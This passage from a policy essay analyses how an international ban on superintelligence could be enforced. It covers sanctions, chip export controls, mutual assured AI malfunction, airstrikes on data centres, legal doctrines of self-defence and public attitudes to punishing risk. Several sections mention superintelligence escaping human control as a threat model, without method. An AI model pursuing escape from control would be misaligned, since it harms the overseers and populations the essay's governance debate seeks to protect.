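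A threat must also come with a believable promise not to punish those who comply. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has undermined this promise by punishing adversaries even after they limited their nuclear programmes. In 2018, for example, the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal. A government deciding whether to surrender its AI chips would therefore have reason to doubt that doing so would protect it from punishment.

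If AI follows the nuclear pattern, an early threat of sanctions could keep most countries from starting a superintelligence project. It would be much less likely to stop the United States or China, whose companies are already well advanced.

### From a suspicion to a sanction

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sets out how members would respond to a suspected violation. If one member's intelligence agency found signs of a hidden data centre in another member country, it would pass the evidence to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. The inspectorate would also take reports from whistleblowers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

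The worried government would then notify the suspected one, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could order an inspection, and the suspected government would have to open the site within 24 hours. The whole process could take about a week.

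If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. The draft lists trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council as steps to try before sabotage or military force, except in an emergency.

These deadlines are short, but sanctions are slow. In Morgan and colleagues' data, the average case lasted 2.4 years and about half lasted more than a year. A forbidden training run might take a few months. Sanctions imposed after its discovery would probably not hurt enough in time to stop it, so the useful part is the threat beforehand. The draft weakens that threat by leaving the penalties to the Council's discretion, because a government considering a violation could not work out what it stood to lose.

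Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the same initial ceiling of 10^24 calculations with much weaker enforcement. Members would report suspected violators to the Security Council, settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and negotiate in good faith to create an enforcement agency. The draft includes no economic penalties, which might make governments more willing to sign the treaty but would also make it easier for them to break.

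The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, made its main trade penalty automatic. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these limits by showing that it met the treaty's standards.

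| Agreement | Economic penalty | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Loss of chips, trade and asset restrictions, visa bans | A decision by the Executive Council or by individual members |
| Miotti's draft | None named | A report to the Security Council, which could choose to act |
| Montreal Protocol | No trade in the banned chemicals | Staying outside the treaty and not meeting its standards |

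By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. Its trade limits helped, but so did a fund that paid poorer countries' costs and the fact that chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Superintelligence has no obvious substitute, but Scher and colleagues suggest offering members of an AI agreement security and access to computing for permitted uses. This might appeal to a country that mainly wants useful AI, but not to one that wants to dominate its rivals.

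The Montreal Protocol has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Nobody imposed sanctions, but Chinese authorities inspected factories and made arrests, and emissions fell again. Publicity may be enough when companies cheat without their government's support, but it is unlikely to work on a government that ordered the violation.

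### A coalition that controls the chips

A treaty on superintelligence has to restrain even the countries that don't sign it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but ignored everyone else, someone else might catch up within a couple of years. They propose that the two countries persuade or pressure nearly all others to join, and deny chips to those that refuse.

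This is plausible because so few companies make advanced chips. MIRI's *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's short account of the agreement, notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. With help from Taiwan and the Netherlands, the coalition could cut off almost all new chip supplies to a country that stayed out. Cold War rivals managed something similar. Bell (2023) lists collaboration with the Soviet Union among the ways the United States built the nuclear nonproliferation regime.

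Chips that countries already own are harder to control. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, would take more than four years to perform 10^24 calculations if they ran at 45% of their rated speed. A thousand of them, worth about $31 million at the draft's prices, would take less than four weeks, but they would need about seven years to reach 10^26. Export controls would therefore have to be extremely tight to enforce the draft's ceiling on an outsider, but they could still hold back much larger runs even if some chips got through.

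### What chip controls on China have achieved

In October 2022 the United States began blocking sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In the EconoFact interview *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024), Drezner compares these controls to CoCom, the Cold War embargo on technology for the Soviet Union, because neither came with a real demand. China cannot get the chips back by promising to stop a particular project. The controls therefore work by incapacitation, and they could deter only if the United States offered to lift them in return for something, such as China joining a treaty.

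U.S. export controls have made AI development harder for Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024 despite the controls, although its range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In one place, 140,000 H100s could perform 10^26 calculations in under three weeks. Chinese companies also got around the controls legally by renting time abroad on advanced chips they could not buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.

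The United States moved against this practice on 16 November 2026, more than four years after the first controls. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). The administration had been more lenient in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25% of the revenue. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) described continuing divisions over foreign chip sales.

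Two days after the new rule, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had ended the sales itself. Its chief executive had resigned the week before, during a board investigation, and American officials were asking who in the company had known about possible violations of the export rules. Nvidia's decision suggests that sellers may be easier to deter than buyers, because American authorities can revoke an American company's licences and imprison its executives but have little power over a Chinese buyer.

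The controls have also given China a strong reason to make its own chips. In August 2023, three years after the United States cut Huawei off from foreign factories, the company released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero, partly because Beijing had discouraged companies from buying American chips.

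Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes experts who expect American pressure to speed up China's move to domestic chips. The newspaper is state-run and has an interest in making the controls look futile, but Huawei's recovery suggests the experts are at least partly right.

Export controls seem to have slowed Chinese AI without stopping it. That may be enough for a country trying to stay ahead for a few years, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, which is long enough for a rich country to build a chip industry. Their coalition's controls would have one big advantage over today's, because China, the most likely alternative supplier, would help enforce them. Meanwhile, the current controls are encouraging China to build a chip industry, which would make China harder to punish if it later broke the agreement.

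### Who bears the cost

Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. ASML made more than a third of its sales in China in 2024, so when the United States asks for tighter controls on chipmaking machines, much of the cost falls on a Dutch company. Each government would prefer to keep its own trade while others give up theirs, since it would still benefit from the protection their controls provide.

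Suppose ten countries are deciding whether to sanction an offender. Joining costs each country $5 billion and raises the chance that the offender stops by five percentage points. If each country values stopping the offender at $40 billion, joining gives it an expected benefit of only $2 billion, so it stays out. But if all ten joined, the chance would rise by 50 points, and each would get an expected benefit of $20 billion at a cost of $5 billion.

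In this example, no country is tempted to free-ride if each values stopping the offender at more than $100 billion. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its citizens would put the figure far higher. Widespread free-riding would therefore suggest that governments do not believe in the danger, or that each thinks its own contribution makes no difference.

Sanctions do seem to work better when countries cooperate. Leaving out negotiated settlements, Morgan and colleagues found that sanctions by several countries succeeded in 51% of cases and those by a single country in 31%. Some of the gap may exist because countries unite more easily against a weak or unpopular target.

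Even close allies violate export controls or fail to stop their companies from doing so. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba broke the CoCom embargo by selling the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers. The Montreal Protocol dealt with free-riding by penalizing countries that stayed out. An AI coalition could do the same by refusing chips to any country that resold them to an offender.

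### When the offender is the United States or China

The two countries most able to build superintelligence are the hardest to punish. Each has a veto in the Security Council, the only UN body that can order every country to impose sanctions. The UN Charter requires them to abstain from Council votes on the peaceful settlement of their own disputes, but it lets them veto sanctions against themselves. Miotti's draft, which sends suspected violators to the Council, would therefore have almost no force against either country.

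Scher and colleagues' draft has the same problem. The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China and, according to MIRI, act by unanimous consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding that it had cheated. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country gather its own intelligence on the other and act on it without the Council's permission.

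Outsiders would struggle to make up the difference. In the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the sanctioning side's economy was typically about 105 times the size of the target's. All other countries together have an economy only about three times the size of America's and five times the size of China's. This comparison is not decisive, because they found that relative size by itself did little to predict success. But they also advised against expecting much from sanctions on targets that are large, stable, hostile and autocratic, and China fits that description when the United States imposes the sanctions.

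Both countries can also retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist. Ten days later, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, cars and weapons. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. If an ordinary trade dispute can make Washington suspend an export control, China has good reason to doubt that the United States would keep up much harsher sanctions for decades.

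The United States has sometimes given way too. In December 2003 it lifted its tariffs on imported steel after the European Union threatened duties on $2.2 billion of American goods, some of them from politically important states. But that was a modest concession, and a European threat of that size would not persuade an American president to give up what looked like a decisive military advantage.

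A treaty could at least stop an offender from using its veto to protect itself. When the Security Council agreed in 2015 to lift sanctions on Iran, it provided that the sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies could not block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that a legal obligation to impose sanctions achieves little if the target's major trading partners ignore it. The United States and China would also have to agree in advance to a clause that could be used against them.

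The most credible penalty either country could threaten is to restart its own AI programme. It could do this without a vote or allies, and the cheat would lose the advantage of building alone. But this would also restart the race, with each country now convinced that it could not trust the other. The threat deters only if both sides expect cheating to be detected before it produces a useful lead. A country whose secret project was already a year ahead might welcome the end of the treaty.

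## Sabotage and military force against nations

A government that cannot stop a rival's project through sanctions can still try to destroy it. Milder penalties partly depend on this threat, because a state that refuses inspections and can withstand sanctions has little else to fear.

Karl Mueller, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes denial from punishment. A threat of denial persuades the target that its attempt will fail, while a threat of punishment persuades it that the harm it would suffer outweighs the gains even if it succeeds. Wrecking a training run is denial, and bombing an army base in retaliation for one is punishment. Threats of denial are usually more credible because carrying them out gives the attacker something it wants, an end to the dangerous project.

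### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a plan based on denial, which means stopping a rival's project from succeeding. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that a great power would disable a rival's AI project before the rival could use superintelligence to gain total dominance. It would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and then to strikes on data centres. If every power expects this, none should try for dominance.

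Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), nations deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to disable them. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Unlike nuclear retaliation, an attack under MAIM comes before the harm it is meant to prevent. The plan works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project, can disable it, would rather do so than lose the AI race, and can keep the conflict from growing into a war.

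### Seeing a dangerous project

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that a frontier data centre is hard to hide because it costs billions of dollars and gives off a great deal of heat. They add that security at most laboratories is too lax to keep out foreign spies.

But satellite images of a data center don't show how capable the model inside is. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and buildings are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter just as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government could also wrongly take chips bought for a national cloud service as evidence of a bid for superintelligence.

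False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a government watches 1,000 projects, of which 50 are dangerous, and its spies flag 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the rest. They would flag 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones. If the government attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments should watch in particular for a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave time to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that a developer could approach that point in steps too small to justify an attack. The rapid automation of Anthropic's research during 2026 supports the objection, because it is hard to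 say when a rival should have become alarmed.

Under MAIM, a government could also threaten an attack to make a rival accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since the government would need the inspections to know when the threat was justified. This problem is serious for a red line based on what a model can do, but less so for one based on the size of a data centre, which outsiders can partly judge from its power supply.

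### Disabling it

Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are vulnerable because the data centres are too big to move underground easily and the chip supply chain is fragile. According to MIRI's essay, sabotage would hurt these projects but would probably delay them rather than stop them, because developers can resume from a saved copy of a model. In the crisis simulations its author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing. The essay notes that these role-playing games are a small sample.

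Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a good argument against trying to destroy a whole industry, but stopping a single training run would take far fewer strikes, at least while the largest runs depend on a few enormous sites.

A delay may also be enough. If a rival is six months ahead, an attack that delays it by eight months puts it two months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country racing under threat would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research.

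But that protection could make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing, but warns that if projects become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

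MAIM requires both superpowers to leave some of their most valuable property open to attack. Its supporters want the two countries to build data centres far from cities and avoid fortifying them in ways that look threatening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends making the AI industry resilient enough that attacking it achieves little. Companies will probably prefer this, since they also have to protect their models from criminals and commercial spies.

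### Preferring a fight to defeat

Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to see a rival's monopoly on superintelligence as a threat to their existence. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that such a monopoly would be one. He argues that even a very capable AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared country's nuclear weapons in a first strike, partly because nobody can rehearse such an attack and the defender can use decoys. A nuclear power confident its weapons would survive would have much less reason to start a war over a data centre. Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could still lead to an attack.

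Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side wins, and says most reports on Chinese officials' views suggest they see it similarly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that once AI can do research by itself, a lead of a few months could quickly become overwhelming.

Suppose Chinese leaders believe that an American project has a 50% chance of leaving China at America's mercy, and that an attack would cut this to 30%. If they consider nuclear war as bad as being at America's mercy, they should attack only if doing so adds less than 20 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. If they instead believe an attack would cut the danger from 10% to 6%, the limit is four points. A threat to attack is therefore hard to believe unless the leaders making it are visibly frightened.

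The attacker also risks retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide it would rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation.

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* later put numbers on the argument. It gives a 70% chance that China will expect superintelligence to disempower it if only America has it. If China expects this, Delaney sees a 60% chance that it will attack or sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The inputs are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even when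 each step is more likely than not.

### Keeping the exchange limited

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is the best-known early critique of MAIM. Mazarr quotes its warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government studies the other's laboratories with near-paranoia. The AI Frontiers article describes how this could lead to war. If one side thinks the other is about to attack its data centres, it has a reason to attack first, and the other side knows it.

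Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They say MAIM would at least add agreed steps, regular talks and inspections. They have a point, because a frightened government might attack even without a published doctrine. But most of the reassurance comes from the talks and inspections, which two governments could agree to without also promising to sabotage each other.

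Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. This is true of denial, since sabotage can ruin a training run whoever is behind it, but secret sabotage does little to warn a rival that it has gone too far. A company whose run fails for no obvious reason may blame a software fault and start again.

### Striking a rogue data centre

In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, defend a similar position in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a companion essay to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to make clear in advance that they would use force, so that they rarely have to use it.

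MAIM would preserve a balance of power between countries that keep developing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want force used to uphold a worldwide ban on superintelligence, because they expect it to kill everyone, including its builders. Under a ban, the offence could be something inspectors can see, such as an undeclared cluster of chips. MIRI's critique of MAIM also recommends drawing red lines of this kind early, although this would delay some of AI's benefits.

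Scher and colleagues included a version of this in their draft treaty. Members could take "protective actions" as a last resort if they had credible evidence and the force was necessary and proportionate. Other members would promise not to retaliate. That promise would lower the risk of escalation within the coalition but would not bind a country outside it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a leader who did not believe in the danger would not want to defy the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain if all of them thought their survival was at stake. This argument is convincing for a small country but much less so for the United States or China, which could answer an airstrike with nuclear weapons. The argument also depends on the great powers already agreeing about the danger, and persuading them may be harder than stopping a few holdouts afterwards.

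### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are less convinced that a treaty would need airstrikes. They argue that superintelligence could start a war, escape control or destroy democracy in the country that built it, so both superpowers would be better off if neither tried. Each would race only out of fear that the other was racing. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs like these:

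| One country's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Build | 2 | 1 |

If a country is sure its rival will hold back, it gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by building. If the rival builds, the country should also build, because it gets 1 instead of 0. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, building would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

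If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a country expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from building. Holding back is better when p is above one in nine, or about 11%. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still be enough to make holding back the better choice. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the country would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back.

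Katzke and Futerman conclude that a treaty might need little enforcement, since the prospect of war could be enough to make informed leaders comply. They also describe a case in which an informed government would build anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build. Inspections that lowered the 20% to 5% would lead them not to build, without the use of military force.

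The argument fails if a government thinks it can control superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. If building alone is worth 12 to that government instead of 2, it will build even when it is certain that its rival won't, so a penalty is necessary. If a successful strike would reduce the 12 to zero, the threat deters the government once it thinks the chance of such a strike is more than one in six, because the expected value of building then falls below the 10 it gets if neither side builds. Many leading developers believe they can control what they are building, so a treaty should not rely on trust alone.

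### Osirak, Stuxnet and Iran

Governments have used force several times to stop another country's nuclear programme. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Historians still argue about whether the raid made an Iraqi bomb less likely.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq's weapons effort had lacked direction before the raid, and that the attack drove Saddam Hussein to start a secret uranium enrichment programme. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the staff grew from about 400 to 7,000, although other experts have questioned his reliability. Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam already wanted a bomb and still did not have one in 1991, when war and UN inspectors ended the programme. Both sides could be partly right, since the raid could have closed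 one route to a bomb while increasing Iraq's effort on another. The new programme was also much harder to detect, and international inspectors missed most of it despite visiting Iraq regularly in the 1980s.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, but it neither stopped Iran's nuclear programme nor started a war. It is widely thought to be the work of the United States and Israel. It probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges, which MIRI puts at 11% of those it could have affected. American officials told *The New York Times* that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Some outside analysts doubted this, because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing.

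On 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing scientists and military commanders. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed within two days. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

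Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike as a precedent for enforcing an AI treaty. It shows that a government will use force against a weapon that does not exist yet. Its results are less encouraging, since the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a much larger war whose aims went beyond the nuclear programme. Iran retaliated across the Gulf. Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. It advised customers to move their work to other regions, and a developer whose training run was attacked would try to do the same.

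In all these cases, the country under attack had no nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and sounded out Moscow about it, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States was unwilling to strike China even before it had nuclear weapons, so a threat to strike its data centres now is hard to believe.

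### Self-defence and imminence

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers also accept self-defence just before an attack. They usually cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, argued that the need for such an act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

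A training run would almost never meet Webster's standard of an imminent attack. The attacker would have to show that the run was about to produce superintelligence, and that the superintelligence would then escape or be used as a weapon against the attacker. If each has a 30% chance, the chance of both is 9%. A government might reasonably refuse to accept a 9% risk of destruction, but a danger that will probably never materialise is far from imminent in Webster's sense.

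Some lawyers prefer a looser test. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that states also consider how likely and how large an attack would be, and whether they would have another chance to prevent it. This test gives the best legal case for striking an AI project, because there may be no chance to act once superintelligence exists. Israel made a similar argument in 1981, saying that bombing the Osirak reactor after it started up would have spread radioactive fallout. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid anyway.

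Hendrycks and Khoja go further, arguing that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. This is a proposal to change the law. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that a state's level of armament is limited only by rules the state has accepted. A treaty could set such a limit, but breaking it would still not be an armed attack.

The law also conflicts with the practical case for acting early. A strike is most likely to succeed while a data centre is half-built, but that is also when it is hardest to justify as self-defence. By the time the danger is plainly imminent, a strike may be too late. The Security Council could authorise force earlier, since it only has to find that there is a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members could veto the decision. The International Court of Justice has also said that threatening force is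 unlawful whenever using it would be, so a policy of deterrence could break the law even if nobody carried out the threat.

Governments sometimes ignore these rules, but a doubtful legal case still makes a threat less believable, because allies may refuse to lend their bases or share the blame.

### What makes a threat credible

A threat of force is easier to believe when the target knows exactly what would trigger it. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement covers military uses of AI and doesn't limit how capable AI may become. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can also deter. They note that no rival has shut down America's power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said precisely how it would respond. But everyone already understands that blacking out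 a country is a hostile act. Large training runs are ordinary business, so a vague threat against them gives developers little idea of when to stop.

The countries making the threat also need evidence that others can check. In 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. A claim that a Chinese model was about to become superintelligent would be even harder to prove, especially if it came from a spy whose identity the United States wanted to protect. Joint inspectors would help, but no international body has the authority to inspect American or Chinese data centres.

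Escalating gradually gives an offender the chance to back down before anyone uses missiles. With AI there may not be time for this, because a training run could finish before sanctions had much effect. A government that couldn't wait would have to start with sabotage or force, and the target might take the attack as the beginning of a war.

As with sanctions, the target also has to believe that it will be safe if it stops. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Its suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how American models behave. But a promise made today may mean little once AI has made the United States much more powerful or a new president has taken office. American voters might not punish a leader for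 breaking a promise to China, particularly if the United States gained from it. Patell and Guest point out, however, that rivals will also be unsure whether superintelligence can give anyone that much power, so a modest increase in their confidence in American restraint might be enough to prevent an attack.

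## Punishing a harm that has never happened

Governments are unlikely to imprison engineers, close companies or bomb data centres unless enough people think the danger justifies it. Sceptics often argue that people won't, for a reason that has nothing to do with how well the penalties would work:

1. People support heavy punishment when a harm is proved or familiar.
2. A catastrophe caused by AI is neither.
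3. So support for punishing those who risk one will be weak.

### Punishing results more than risks

In 2011 a woman in Massachusetts drove to work the morning after a night out, still over the legal alcohol limit, and hit a truck, killing two people. According to *Moral Dilemma #4*, a discussion of the case, a court sentenced her to 12 years in prison, but drunk drivers who kill nobody pay a fine of about $750.

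*Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment on whether ordinary people also punish results more than intentions. One player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice to roll. One die usually gave that player everything, another usually split the money evenly, and the third usually gave everything to the other player, but any die could produce any of these results. The second player could then raise or lower the first player's payoff by up to $9. On average, choosing the selfish die instead of the fair one cost the first player $1.47, while getting a selfish result instead of a fair one cost $4.29, whichever die had produced it. Of the 30 people who responded to the rolls, 11 considered only the result and none considered only the choice of die.

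About half of the $4.29 probably came from a dislike of unequal shares, because a selfish result still cost $2.17 when the first player could not choose the dice. The rest looks like a penalty for bad luck, and it was larger than the penalty for choosing selfishly. However, the stakes were small and punishing was free.

In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) asked people about a man who confronts a suspected intruder in his house. Participants usually wanted heavy punishment only if the outcome was bad and they thought the man had been negligent. A company that takes a reckless risk with a training run but causes no harm meets only the negligence condition.

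People focus less on results when they can compare cases. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, wrote two versions of a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes. In one version he drowns, and in the other she finds him standing where she left him. People who read only one version judged the unlucky mother more harshly. Most people who read both thought the two mothers equally to blame, although the result still affected their views on punishment more than their views on blame. Legislators writing a general rule have to consider lucky and unlucky offenders together, so they should find it easier to punish the risk itself than a jury that sees only one case.

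People also don't follow deterrence theory when they set penalties. Becker's reasoning implies that a crime that is hard to detect needs a heavier sentence. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, gave 336 students descriptions of crimes such as embezzlement and dumping toxic waste. When the crime was more blameworthy, the average sentence rose from several months in prison to slightly more than a year. It did not measurably change when the crime was harder to detect or the sentence more public. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), people also ignored how likely the offender was to commit the crime again.

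They may not notice that they judge this way. Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, found in two nationally representative samples that people liked laws based on deterrence in the abstract but often rejected the results of applying them. People could therefore support a 20-year sentence for building superintelligence but object when a court imposes it on a likeable engineer.

Opinions about what offenders deserve are not fixed, though. In *Putting Desert in Its Place*, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013) found that people largely agree on which crimes are worse than others but much less on how long sentences should be. Many people might also think that someone who knowingly gambled with everyone's lives for profit deserved a severe penalty. Supporters of AI penalties may therefore do better to argue that such gambling is wrong than that long sentences would deter it.

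Taking away a licence may also win more support than prison. *To Punish or to Leave* proposes that people consider both intentions and results when they punish others, but only intentions when they choose whom to deal with in future. If voters think about AI companies in the same way, they could be willing to stop a reckless company from operating before they would imprison its staff.

### Offences that need no victim

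The law already punishes many people who have hurt nobody. In 2009 a British court gave Abdulla Ahmed Ali a life sentence, with a minimum of 40 years, for plotting to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. The police had arrested the plotters before any of them boarded a plane. Developing a biological weapon can also bring a life sentence in the United States, even if nobody falls ill.

But those offenders intend to kill, or at least to have the means to. Most AI developers do not, so drunk driving is a closer comparison. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Americans drove drunk about 127 million times in 2020. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed 11,654 people that year, or roughly one for every 11,000 trips. A training run with only a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth would cause 8,000 deaths in expectation, far more than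 a drunk driver's trip. If estimates of the risk from AI are even roughly right, its size is no reason for leniency.

Drunk driving has a long, verifiable record of deaths, yet the usual penalty is still mild. Attitudes hardened in the United States partly because of campaigners such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which Candace Lightner founded in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter. Good Authority's *Traffic fines and retrospective and prospective decision analysis* describes how dangerous drivers can escape heavy punishment whether or not they hurt anyone. People see no serious harm to punish when nobody is hurt, and they may call a death terrible luck. A reckless AI company could escape heavy punishment for the same reasons.

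These offences suggest that people will punish malicious offenders severely for creating a risk, and careless offenders mildly if the danger is familiar. A well-meaning developer who creates an unfamiliar danger fits neither pattern.

Research on fear, however, suggests that people can want strict regulation of a hazard that has done little harm. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in 1987 that people judge hazards largely by how much they dread them and by how new and poorly understood the hazards are. Dread is strongest for dangers that seem uncontrollable and catastrophic. Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity, although it had killed few people. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated.

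Superintelligence, as its critics describe it, should also score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. So the claim that people support strict measures only against proved or familiar harms is too simple. But unfamiliarity increased demand for regulation much less than dread did, and it is hard to dread a technology that is useful for everyday tasks such as helping children with homework. Slovic's subjects also wanted strict regulation, which doesn't mean they would support imprisoning engineers.

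### Speculative and unprecedented

Critics often call an AI catastrophe both speculative and unprecedented. A risk is speculative if informed people cannot agree on its probability, and unprecedented if the harm has never happened.

| | It has happened before | It has never happened |
|---|---|---|
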